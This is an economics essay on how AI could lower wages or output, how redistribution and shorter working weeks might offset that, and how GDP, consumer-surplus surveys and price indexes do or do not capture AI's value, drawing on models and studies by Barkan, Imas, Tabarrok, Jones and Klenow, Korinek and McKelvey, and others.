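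### How better machines can reduce output

Casey Barkan's *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) models how output can fall when AI lowers wages. Its economy has a single company, which faces no competition for customers or workers. When machines become good enough, the company replaces its workforce because doing so reduces its wage bill by more than its sales, and output falls by about 40 percent. In 2025 Barkan showed that output can fall in a competitive economy too.

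The competitive economy has a fixed amount of capital, which owners can use in two ways. The old technology needs workers and the automated one does not:

*output from the old technology = √(capital × hours)*

*output from the automated technology = A × capital*

Here A is the productivity of automation, which rises as AI improves. Workers own no capital, and the hours they offer depend only on the wage:

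*hours = 1 − 1/wage*

Nobody works unless the wage is above 1. This threshold is called the reservation wage. Barkan gives three reasons to expect one: pay may be too low to live on, people may prefer to live on savings or benefits, and a legal minimum may stop firms from paying less.

With one unit of capital and no automation, capital earns a return of 0.207. Once A exceeds 0.207, owners move capital to the automated technology until it earns the same return in both uses. The remaining workers have less equipment, so each hour they work produces less, and the wage falls to 1/(4A).

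| Productivity of automation (A) | Wage | Hours | Workers' pay | Owners' income | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.207 | 1.207 | 0.172 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.414 |
| 0.23 | 1.087 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 0.230 | 0.317 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.414 | below 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.414 | 0.414 |

While A rises by 21 percent, from 0.207 to 0.25, output falls by 40 percent. After that, machines do all the work and output rises in proportion to A, but it returns to its earlier peak only when A reaches 0.414, twice the level at which the decline began.

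Competition does not prevent the fall, because each owner and worker is making the choice that is better for them. An owner who moves a machine to automated production earns slightly more from it. A worker who quits values the free time more than the lost pay.

### Owners could compensate workers, but nobody makes them

GDP overstates the harm here. Workers lose all their pay, 0.207, but they value the free time they gain at about 0.189. Under the preferences Barkan assumes, a payment of 0.018 would leave them as well off as before. The owners' income rises by 0.043, so they could make that payment and still be 0.025 better off.

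Nobody in the model compensates the workers, so automation leaves the owners richer and the workers worse off. Compensating them would take only about 7 percent of the reduced GDP, but only because they chose to stop working. If firms instead laid off the same people, for example because of a minimum wage, and those people placed no value on their extra time, compensation would take the full 0.207, or 83 percent of GDP. The owners' gain would cover only about a fifth of that, so the fall in output would be a loss for society as a whole.

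### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The 40 percent figure depends on an extreme response to pay. In the model, a 17 percent wage cut, from 1.207 to 1, is enough to make everyone stop working. People respond so strongly because they have the preferences of someone who already receives nearly ten times their pay from another source.

Barkan also tries a milder case, in which people start out working half as much as they would at an unlimited wage. Output then falls by about 8 percent, which is still twice the fall in US GDP in the 2008 recession. At the low point, the wage is 29 percent below its starting level and people work about 41 percent less.

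Even this response is large relative to the evidence on labour supply. The table keeps Barkan's two technologies and fixed capital but uses a different assumption about how people choose their hours.

| Labour supply | Largest fall in output |
|---|---|
| Barkan's first example | 40% |
| Barkan's milder case | 8% |
| Workers own all the capital in equal shares (σ = 1, φ = 0.5) | 1.7% |
| Workers own no capital, and hours fall by 0.18% for each 1% fall in pay | 0.3% |
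| Workers own no capital (σ = 1) | none |

The 0.18 in the fourth row is the IFS researchers' estimate of the elasticity. In the last row, hours do not change and output never falls. If σ is above 1, as the long-run record suggests, people without capital work more when their pay falls, and output rises from the start.

These estimates may not apply if pay falls far, because some people would then be better off on benefits. Barkan's 2024 paper also models people who need a minimum income to survive. They work longer as pay falls, until they can no longer feed themselves and stop working. A rich country could prevent this with benefits, although Barkan warns that even a temporary fall in output could reduce the tax revenue that pays for them.

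The result also depends on the assumption that capital is fixed. If the numbers are annual and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, owners who invested half of their income of 0.25 would increase the capital stock by 7.5 percent a year. Output would return to 0.414 in about seven years, even if AI stopped improving. Wages would not recover, because in this model the wage depends only on A once owners use both technologies.

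A long slump is hard to produce, even without new investment. The slump would end once A doubled, which would take less than three years if A grew by 30 percent a year. At 3.6 percent a year it would take about 20 years, but owners would have plenty of time to build more machines.

Lower wages could also shrink the capital stock if most of a country's saving comes from wages. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save for retirement out of their wages, and those savings fund the capital stock. Better software at first raises national income by 7.8 percent. Later, the accumulated software reduces demand for programmers, wages fall by 25 percent and people save less. The capital stock shrinks by 65 percent, and income ends up 4.2 percent below where it started. With a much higher saving rate,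 the same technology makes people permanently better off.

Each period in that model lasts 30 to 40 years, which gives governments and pension funds a long time to react. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) asks when saving from capital and AI income would be enough to fund further automation without any saving from wages. If owners save much of their income, as rich people generally do, that point could come before falling wages reduce the capital stock much.

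### Preparing for lower wages, or for riches

People can have a strong incentive to work more before AI takes their jobs. Suppose someone expects to work for another 20 years and then live on savings for 20 more, earning no interest and spending the same amount every year. If they learn that their job will last only 10 years, then with σ at 1 and φ at 0.5 they would work 26 percent more while they can, such as 50 hours a week instead of 40. They would also save three quarters of their pay instead of half. Total output would be higher before AI arrived, and the economy would have more capital when it did. People who expect AI to make them rich would instead work less and spend more straight away.

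Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, compares how the two attitudes affect saving, but not hours worked, which are fixed in the model. AI replaces all workers on an unknown date, and productivity starts to grow by 30 percent a year. In one version, each household then receives a share of the income from AI labour in proportion to its wealth on that date. Households save about 80 percent of output at first to avoid being left behind. Because they are identical and save the same amount, none gets ahead, and all have given up consumption for nothing. One-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, depending on when people expect AI to arrive.

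In the other version, a household's share does not depend on its wealth. People expect to be rich whatever they do, so they save less. For the first 5 to 12 years, they run down the economy's capital and consume more than the economy produces. One-year interest rates are only about 3 percent.

Maresca calls the 80 percent figure extreme and thinks real households would respond less. Few people seem to be preparing on anything like that scale today. But the comparison shows why the effect of a fast-growth forecast on hours and saving, before the growth arrives, depends on whether people expect to share in the gains.

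### When the owners already have enough

Falling wages could also reduce output by reducing spending. Imas illustrates this with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, who live on fish and coconuts. Machines take over the fishing, and the workers move to picking coconuts. Then machines take over that work too, and the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 units although its machines could make 10,000.

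To see how much wages would have to fall, Imas uses a model in which firms produce only what people buy:

*output = basic spending ÷ (1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)*

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20. With a labour share of 60 percent, people spend an average of 62 cents of each extra dollar. Basic spending, which does not depend on income, is 38, so output is 100. AI then reduces the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. People already have most of what they want, so basic spending rises only to 40. Average spending from each extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents, and output drops to 52.

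Lower wages would reduce output only if several conditions held together. Owners must want little more than they already have, even when products get cheaper or new ones appear. Their savings must not fund investment, and the government must not intervene. In Imas's example, output would start to fall once the labour share dropped below 57 percent, so a mild version of this effect should be easy to spot. Workers' share of US business output is now at its lowest since 1947, yet output is still growing.

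Investment is an important reason for that. Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), a reply to a popular story about an AI-driven crash, points out that every dollar of output is income for somebody. If workers receive less, owners receive more. Owners spend part of this income, and the rest finances investment such as data centres.

The accounting is correct, but it holds at any level of output, including a depressed one. Savings become investment only if somebody wants to invest at the going interest rate. In Imas's example with investment added, investment would have to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50 percent to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to cause that rise, output falls to about 37. For now the problem is too much demand, since the AI boom is adding to it while inflation is already above target.

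*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competing firms will automate too much even if they all see the danger. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving, but the worker's lost spending reduces sales across the industry, so most of the loss falls on its rivals. Suppose AI costs 30 percent as much as a worker, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. In an industry with many firms, automation is then twice the level that would maximise the firms' total profits. A basic income would not change this incentive, but a tax on automation could.

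Their argument is about profits more than GDP. In the basic model, the industry produces as much after automation as before, and weaker demand only lowers its prices. The calculation also leaves out the benefit to customers who pay those lower prices. When owners spend some of their extra income in the industry, the problem shrinks but does not disappear.

Imas concludes that AI will probably not make the economy shrink, but that weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of forecasts. People have kept finding new things to want, from air conditioning to video games, and governments would probably act before output fell. Imas favours a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, with shares that people cannot sell. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) also finds that the long-run effect of automation depends on who owns the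 gains as well as on productivity.

The economist Alex Tabarrok calculates how much redistribution would be necessary in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*. The aim is to keep workers' total income, after ten years, at least as high as it would be without AI:

| View of AI | Annual growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
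| Little displacement, little extra output | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| New work for people as well as automation | 4.1% | 51.4% | none |
| Machines take over most work | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

Even in the last row, the transfer is modest because the economy has grown so much. If the labour share fell to 22.9 percent while growth stayed at 2 percent a year, the transfer would have to be 37 percent of GDP. Tabarrok also acknowledges that particular workers can suffer large losses that don't show up in a total.

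Transfers would raise the lowest wage people would accept, so some people would stop working. Where AI has already pushed wages down, this would reduce output only slightly, because an hour of work adds little to production.

### Unemployment or a three-day week

Tabarrok's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) compares an economy with 40 percent unemployment to one with a three-day working week. Total hours are the same whether 60 percent of people work full time or everybody works 60 percent of full time. The unemployment sounds like a catastrophe and the shorter week like a great success, and Tabarrok attributes the difference to distribution. Americans have already cut their working hours by this much, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today, without a lasting rise in unemployment.

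However, hourly pay rose greatly over that period. Cutting the working week from five days to three leaves weekly earnings unchanged only if hourly pay rises by 67 percent. If AI lowers wages, people on a three-day week would be much poorer unless they also had income from capital or the government.

Employers may not offer shorter weeks either. *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Michael Manos, a technology executive at Dun & Bradstreet who had cut an eight-hour job to two hours and now expected "20 hours of work" from the time. Tabarrok suggests that governments could pay an AI dividend and create more public holidays.

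The workers in Barkan's model leave work by choice, so their free time makes up for most of their lost pay. The unemployed cognitive workers in Anthropic's extreme scenario want a job and cannot find one. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews what happens to people in each situation. After plant closures in Denmark, workers who lost their jobs were 79 percent more likely to die in the year of the closure and still 11 percent more likely 20 years later. Denmark has generous benefits, so money alone does not seem to prevent the harm.

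Retired people also have no job, but more than 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. Dissatisfied retirees are often among the 20 to 30 percent who feel they were forced to retire. People in this group report worse physical and mental health than voluntary retirees, even after researchers adjust for differences in health and income. Some unemployed people become happier when they reach retirement age, even though their income and daily routine stay the same.

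Most people do not stop working completely when they are free to. In several studies of lottery winners in Sweden and the United States, 85 to 89 percent kept working, including in an American study where the average prize was $7.2 million. They tended to use the money to work shorter hours or take a few weeks of unpaid leave. This suggests that if people could choose, a large rise in unearned income would lead to something closer to Tabarrok's three-day week than to mass withdrawal from work.

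The unemployment rate does not always show why people are not working. Before oil prices crashed in 2014, the Gulf states offered their citizens well-paid public jobs with light workloads, and by 2001 most of these countries employed over 60 percent of their national workforce in the public sector. According to Chan and colleagues, many young citizens were unemployed because they preferred waiting for such a job to taking a private one. Their reservation wages were high because the state had promised them better jobs, and they risked having no good alternative if it could no longer afford to provide them.

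## Leisure, unpaid work and free services outside GDP

When someone chooses to move to a three-day week, GDP falls by the value of the lost work but doesn't count the free time they gain. GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home and most of the benefit people get from a free chatbot. Growth figures could therefore understate how much AI improves people's lives, although they can also overstate it.

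### Where GDP stops

GDP mostly covers goods and services that someone pays for, either directly or through taxes. CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA* lists a few unsold things that international rules also count, including goods people make for themselves, such as food that a farming family grows and eats, and the housing that homeowners provide for themselves. Other unpaid services that people perform for their own household do not count, so a parent who cooks and minds the children adds nothing to GDP, while a paid cook and a nanny add their wages.

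Dynan and Sheiner (2018), in *GDP as a Measure of Economic Well-being*, explain that the economists who designed GDP set its boundary partly for convenience. Governments were mainly interested in market production because they wanted to plan for war and manage demand, and they had no reliable data on unpaid work. The boundary is also inconsistent, since GDP includes the rental value of owner-occupied homes but not the value of cars to the owners who drive them. Simon Kuznets, whose methods became the basis for the official US figures, warned Congress in 1934 that national income was a poor guide to a nation's welfare.

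A program that a company writes with AI for its own use counts as investment in GDP, but one that a family writes with AI for its household budget isn't counted. If a parent stops paying a tutor $50 a lesson because the child learns just as much from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $50 a lesson until the parent spends the money on something else.

Even for things people buy, GDP records only the price and leaves out consumer surplus, the extra amount they would have been willing to pay. A free chatbot has no price, so its whole value to the user is consumer surplus. The company behind it pays for staff and computing, but with no revenue, it records those costs as a loss, which cancels them out of GDP. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter for the new international rules, proposes a supplementary account for free online services and leaves GDP itself unchanged.

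An account that included all unpaid work would still leave out leisure. Statisticians count an activity as household production if you could delegate it, a test that Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, calls the "third person" criterion. Cleaning your kitchen meets this test because somebody else could do it, but going for a walk does not.

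### What a shorter week is worth

Suppose labour is the only input, so pay equals output, and there are no taxes. A typical employee works 40 hours a week at $25 an hour and produces $1,000 of output. AI then doubles output per hour, and the wage rises to $50. The employee could earn $2,000 by working the same hours, but chooses to work 30 hours and earn $1,500. If everyone does this, GDP rises by 50 percent.

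The employee turned down $500 in exchange for ten hours of free time, so those hours must be worth at least $500 to them. They are therefore at least as well off as if they had kept their old hours and earned $2,000, in which case GDP would have doubled. If the change took 15 years, GDP would grow by 2.7 percent a year, but people would gain at least as much as they would from 4.7 percent annual growth with no change in hours.

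The evidence on hours doesn't support a cut as large as 25 percent when pay doubles, but the argument works for a cut of any size. If people worked 10 percent less, GDP would rise by 80 percent, and they would still gain at least as much as if they had kept their hours and doubled their income.

Putting a dollar value on all leisure, however, would make growth look slower in percentage terms. If the employee is awake for 100 hours a week, leisure rises from 60 hours to 70. At the old wage of $25 an hour, the total value of goods and leisure rises from $2,500 to $3,250. This $750 gain is larger than the $500 gain in GDP, but it is an increase of only 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for GDP, because the 60 hours of leisure the employee already had are still valued at $25 an hour.

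### Taxes, lost jobs and work people value

Income tax weakens this conclusion because people who work less lose less in take-home pay than the economy loses in output. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) uses a US tax rate of 35.3 percent on an extra dollar of earnings. At that rate, the employee gives up about $324 for the ten hours, while output falls by $500. The other $176 is tax that would have paid for public services or benefits. The free time may therefore be worth only $324, which makes the guaranteed gain equivalent to an 82 percent rise in GDP instead of a doubling. If the loss in take-home pay were only about two fifths of the loss in output, as it was for the Swedish lottery winners, the guaranteed gain would be equivalent to a 71 percent rise.

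If people lose their jobs against their will, their wage is no guide to the value of their time. Dynan and Sheiner mention this as one reason leisure is hard to value. A better guide is the reservation wage, the lowest wage a person would accept to work. Someone who earned $50 an hour but would have worked for $20 gains free time worth about $20 an hour.

People can also value work for the company, routine or status it provides. Someone who chooses shorter hours has already taken this into account, but someone who loses a job has not had that choice. If they would rather do the work unpaid than be idle, an extra free hour has negative value for them.

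The table applies these cases to the same example, in which total hours fall by a quarter and GDP rises by 50 percent. The last column gives the rise in GDP that would be worth as much with no change in hours.

| Why hours fall | Value of an extra free hour | Equivalent rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| People choose shorter hours, no tax | at least $50 | at least 100% |
| People choose shorter hours, 35.3% tax | at least $32 | at least 82% |
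| A quarter of workers lose their jobs but would have worked for $20 an hour | $20 | 70% |
| A quarter lose their jobs and place no value on the time | $0 | 50% |
| A quarter lose their jobs and would pay $10 an hour to have the work back | −$10 | 40% |

In the last three rows, three out of four workers earn $2,000 a week and the fourth earns nothing. The totals treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone, so they overstate how good these cases are.

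People who keep their jobs can also lose work they value. A translator who now spends the day correcting machine drafts may produce twice as much but enjoy the work much less, and GDP measures only the increase in output.

### A welfare measure with leisure in it

Jones and Klenow combine consumption, leisure, mortality and inequality in one number. They imagine a person who is about to live as a random resident of some country, without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, work long hours or die young. They then ask what share of American consumption would make life as a random American equally attractive. In a simplified form, their answer is:

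*log of relative welfare = gap in log consumption + gap in the value of leisure − ½ × gap in the variance of log consumption + % gap in life expectancy × value of a year of life*

The variance of log consumption measures inequality. It lowers welfare because an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already consumes a lot.

Their comparison of France with the United States, from data for the mid-2000s, shows how much these adjustments matter:

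| Adjustments, each added to those above it | France, as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|
| Income per person | 67 |
| People consume a smaller share of income | 58 |
| Shorter working hours (535 a year per person, against 877) | 63 |
| More equal consumption | 69 |
| More equal working hours | 79 |
| Longer life expectancy (80.1 years, against 77.4) | 92 |

The French work fewer hours in total and share them more evenly, and adjusting for both raises Jones and Klenow's estimate of French welfare by about 23 percent. The distribution of hours matters because they assume that the burden of work rises with the square of hours, so one person working 60 hours and another working none is worse than two people working 30 each.

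France is unusual. Income and welfare have a correlation of 0.98 across the 13 countries with detailed data, and many poorer countries do worse on welfare than on income because people there die younger. GDP is a good guide to which countries are rich, but a worse guide to the effects of a technology that changes working hours, health or distribution.

The result also depends on the preferences that Jones and Klenow assign to everyone. If we apply their formula to the earlier example, using US averages and cutting everybody's hours by a quarter, welfare rises by about 80 percent, which is more than the 50 percent rise in GDP but less than a doubling. Under these preferences, people would not cut their hours when their pay doubled, so by that standard the shorter week is partly a mistake. The formula also counts the time people spend unemployed as leisure.

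Longer lives could raise welfare more than shorter working hours. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare on this measure grew by an average of 3.1 percent a year, compared with 2.1 percent for income. Rising life expectancy added more than a percentage point to annual welfare growth in most of the world. People in France live 2.7 years longer than Americans, which is worth about as much as a 17 percent rise in consumption. If AI led to medicine that gave Americans those extra years, GDP would include only what they paid for the treatment.

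### What people would accept to give up chatbots

In a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate that the consumer surplus from AI in the United States was $97 billion in 2024. Collis multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month for 12 months. AI companies' US revenue that year was about $7 billion, so users received about 93 percent of the combined surplus and revenue.

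Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated such monthly values by asking AI users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the share of people who refused at each price. The median value is the price at which half would accept, and the mean is the area under the curve up to $500.

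| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The surplus had reached $183 billion by July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. All the growth since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

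This surplus rose by $67 billion in a year, or about 0.2 percent of US GDP. Counting it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth, roughly three times the annual productivity effect that Acemoglu forecasts.

The weakest part of the estimate is the mean, which is about eleven times the median in the March survey and depends heavily on the $500 cap. A curve that matches the published mean and median gives a mean of about $65 with a $200 cap, about $200 with a $1,000 cap, and an infinite mean with no cap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the $500 cap conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused even that amount, but a different cap could halve the total or raise it by well over 50 percent.

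Nobody in these surveys had to give up anything, and people may answer carelessly when no money is at stake. An earlier study of Facebook, summarised by Brynjolfsson (2025), was designed to give people a reason to answer truthfully, and they valued the service at a median of $37.76 a month. People can evidently place a high value on a free service even when their answers have consequences. The answers about AI may still be inaccurate, although a constant bias would affect the year-to-year change less than the level.

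Some of the surplus may already be in GDP. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for their job, and those who did valued it more. If a freelance designer would refuse $500 to give up AI because it brings in an extra $600 of work, GDP already includes the $600.

Individual valuations can also exceed the value to society. A student might demand a large sum to give up AI while classmates keep it, but much less if the whole class had to give it up. The survey also did not measure harms such as compulsive use or lost skills.

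Other features of the estimate make it too low. It counts only users aged 18 to 64, and respondents may overlook the AI built into search engines and other products. Losing AI for a year may also harm users more than twelve times as much as losing it for a month.

The $183 billion surplus is a reasonable measure of what AI users would lose without AI, but comparing it with GDP needs care because GDP leaves out the surplus from other products too. For example, people would pay far more for drinking water than they do. Adding the AI surplus to GDP would therefore mix the total value of one product with the prices of all the others.

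### Household work

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis values unpaid household work in a separate account. According to its *Expanded Indicators in U.S. Household Production Statistics*, this work made up 16 percent of a broader measure of GDP in 2024 and 30 percent of a broader measure of consumption. Adding it would raise ordinary GDP by about 19 percent.

Korinek and colleagues leave AI's use in household production out of their scenarios because it is largely outside GDP. They refer to the consumer-surplus study, which they cite as Nguyen and colleagues, for the value of this use, but that survey does not separate household tasks from entertainment or paid work.

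Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, provide more direct evidence from records of web browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households choose whether to use ChatGPT, so simply comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Blank and colleagues instead measured how much of each household's browsing in 2021 was on sites that ChatGPT could later replace, and used this to predict which households would adopt it.

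Adopting ChatGPT raised the share of households' browsing time that went to leisure by about 30 percentage points. Time on productive tasks, such as studying, looking for a job or researching a purchase, did not change, even though households mostly used ChatGPT for those tasks. Using a model of how people divide their time, Blank and colleagues infer that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

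The efficiency figure is much less certain than the change in browsing. Leisure browsing rose more than fourfold while productive browsing did not fall, so the extra time must have come from activities the data do not cover. These could be chores, but also television or phone use. The 2021 starting point is another concern, because many people were then studying and working at home. The households that did this most may have returned to more leisure browsing by 2024 whether or not they used ChatGPT, though the controls for demographics and types of browsing should remove some of this effect.

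Chatbots can't cook dinner or bathe a child, so they still can't do most household work. Robots could reduce the time people spend on it far more. Adults in rich countries spent an average of 18 hours a week on such work in the surveys by Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos. If robots halved that, the average adult would gain nine hours a week. GDP would include the price of the robots and fall by the wages of any cleaners they replaced, but it would leave out the nine hours.

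Even the separate account would miss much of the benefit. Bridgman explains that it values household production at cost, mainly by multiplying hours of work by a wage. If a household produces the same meals and clean rooms in half the time, the dollar value of its labour falls by half, so the account would record a decline in household production even though the household had become more productive.

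### When GDP rises by more than welfare

Work that moves from the home to the market raises GDP even if people end up with the same services. Conversable Economist's *The Economic Value of Household Production* (2019) reports that counting household production would have raised US GDP by 37 percent in 1965, but only 23 percent in 2017. GDP therefore grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster over those 52 years than it would have with household production included. An AI boom that drew more parents into paid work, and their children into paid care, would have the same effect.

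GDP also includes spending that only repairs or prevents harm. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab points out that accidents, pollution and disasters can raise GDP through repairs and clean-up. Moll and Imas worry about cyber incidents caused by AI. If a cyberattack destroys $10 billion of equipment, GDP includes the $10 billion that firms spend to replace it and does not subtract the loss. When the economy is at full capacity, the repairs take workers from other production, so GDP may not rise. People still have less than they would without the attack.

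Spending on protection has a similar effect if households or governments pay for it. If criminals use AI to commit more fraud and households respond by buying AI to detect it, GDP rises by what they spend on the software, but people are at best as safe as before.

People also waste money competing for a fixed prize. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and each pays $20 for an AI service that improves applications. GDP rises by $2,000, but still only ten people get jobs. The service may help employers choose better candidates, but it could make the choice harder if it makes every application look equally good. Lawsuits, university admissions and house purchases can become similar contests.

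Such contests also affect the value of shorter hours. If people work partly to keep ahead of their neighbours, each person's long hours make the others feel poorer, so a general cut in hours would be worth more to people than their own choices suggest. This could offset some of the effect of income tax in the earlier table.

GDP counts a dollar the same way whoever receives it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the labour share falls so far that workers' total pay is almost the same as without AI. Owners of capital receive nearly all of the 32 percent gain in GDP, and almost one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

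Under Jones and Klenow's approach, the welfare gain from growth depends on how it is distributed. Suppose ten people each consume $50,000, and total consumption then rises by 50 percent. If everyone shares the gain equally, welfare rises by 50 percent. If one person receives all of it, that person's consumption rises sixfold, but the welfare gain across the group is only equivalent to a 20 percent rise in everyone's consumption. Some of the gain may also leave the country. Dynan and Sheiner note that GDP includes foreign-owned production, so a country full of foreign-owned data centres could have a much higher GDP without its residents becoming much richer.

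Investment raises GDP immediately, but people benefit only if it later produces something they want. If GDP rose by 15 percent during an AI boom while investment went from 20 to 35 percent of output, consumption would fall by about 7 percent. The sacrifice may be worthwhile, since more machines can mean more consumption later. But in Jones and Klenow's data, China's low share of consumption made welfare there about 27 percent lower relative to income than it would have been with the American share.

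Part of that investment only replaces what wears out. If a country owns $1 trillion of AI chips that last five years, it has to spend $200 billion a year to keep the same capacity. GDP includes that $200 billion, while net domestic product subtracts it. Under the new international rules, net measures also subtract the depletion of natural resources, according to the IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026).

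Neither figure would correct for a data centre that turned out to be useless. Statisticians record it at cost when it is built. If nobody needs it, the owners lose money and later output is lower than they had hoped, but GDP for the boom years still includes the full cost.

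## How price indexes turn cheaper and new goods into growth

To calculate real GDP, statisticians have to decide how much of each change in GDP's dollar value came from prices and how much from quantities. AI makes this unusually hard because the price of a given capability falls quickly and new products keep replacing old ones.

### Weighting growth by spending

Statisticians cannot add haircuts to computer chips, so they weight the growth of each product by its share of spending:

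*growth in real GDP ≈ sum over all products of (share of spending × growth in quantity)*

If output of a product that makes up 5 percent of spending doubles and nothing else changes, real GDP rises by about 5 percent. If the product's price then falls so far that its share of spending drops to 1 percent, the next doubling adds only about 1 percent.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis updates the weights every quarter and links the growth rates together to get chain-weighted GDP. For each link, it calculates growth at the old prices and at the new ones, then takes the geometric mean, known as a Fisher index. The averaging matters when prices change a lot within one link. Suppose the price falls by about 90 percent during the first doubling itself, reducing the share from 5 to 1 percent. Real GDP then rises by 5 percent at the old prices, 0.5 percent at the new ones and 2.7 percent on the Fisher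 index.

The next table shows an AI service that starts at 1 percent of spending and doubles its output every year, while output in the rest of the economy stays constant.

| Fall in its price each year | Share of spending after ten years | Points added to growth in year 1 | Points added in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.006% | 0.7 | less than 0.01 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 25% | 37% | 0.9 | 25 |

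Output rises about a thousandfold in every row. In the top row, people have little use for more of the service, so they spend less on it each year and the rise in output eventually adds almost nothing to GDP growth. In the bottom row, they find so many new uses for the service that their spending on it rises by half every year.

The tiny weight in the top row is correct, because a price reflects what one more unit is worth to the buyer, and someone who already has all the translation they want gains almost nothing from another thousand pages. GDP recorded the larger gains from the earlier price cuts, when translation was still a noticeable share of spending.

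In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the growth of AI output separately from the rest of the economy. They treat US data centres and AI laboratories as an island economy that imports electricity and labour. The island's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, 145 percent more than in 2024. Adjusted for the falling price of a given level of AI capability, it grew by about 2,600 percent.

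GDP counts only final products, and firms buy much of this output as an input. An accountant's AI subscription raises GDP only if the accountant produces more with it. Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that the whole quality gain passed into final output. On that assumption, AI would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025. The bound depends on how often the weights are updated. The island made up about 0.35 percent of US GDP in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, and updating the weights continuously lowers the 2025 bound to roughly 2 points.

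AI could have a much larger weight if it took over work that people now do for pay. Buyers would then compare its price with a wage instead of with last year's model, and Korinek and McKelvey think the price might fall more slowly. In that case, the bottom row of the table would be the better guide.

### The price of light

A price index has to compare like with like. The simplest kind, a matched-model index, does this by following the price of the same product from one period to the next. It works badly when improvements arrive in new products. If this year's $1,000 computer is twice as good as last year's, and both models stay at $1,000 while they are on sale, the index shows no change even though the price of computing has halved.

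A hedonic index deals with this by estimating how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, then tracking the price of a fixed set of features. The US consumer price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. Conversable Economist (2026) explains that this index tracked the price of a machine with the features of a standard 2005 computer, which few people still wanted by 2018.

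In a 1996 study of lighting, the economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light itself rather than the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity. From 1800 to 1992, a conventional index of lighting prices rose three- to fivefold, while the dollar price of a given amount of light fell by a factor of more than 300. The conventional index therefore overstated price growth by a factor of 900 to 1,600, or about 3.6 percent a year.

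Spending shares also limit how much these price errors distort GDP. If light had taken up 1 percent of spending throughout, correcting a thousandfold error would raise GDP at the end of the period by only 7 percent, or 0.04 percentage points of growth a year. The lighting example matters more as a warning that price indexes may be wrong for other products too. Korinek and McKelvey cite Jerry Hausman's finding that the US price index for telephone services rose 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out mobile phones. But they also accept later research concluding that such errors were too small to explain the weak productivity growth of recent decades.

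### What an AI model costs

AI companies usually charge software developers by the token, roughly a fragment of a word. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of models already on sale fell by about 7 percent a year, while the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year. The difference comes from new models, which tend to cost about as much as the weaker models they replace.

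Other methods give much larger falls. The table's last column shows what each would imply if spending on AI doubled in a year.

| Method | Fall in price per year | Growth in real AI output if spending doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Same models over time (Zhu) | 7% | 2.1-fold |
| Hedonic index of posted prices (Zhu) | 40% | 3.3-fold |
| Hedonic index weighted by use (*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*) | 70% | 6.7-fold |
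| Cheapest model at each level of capability (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 32-fold |

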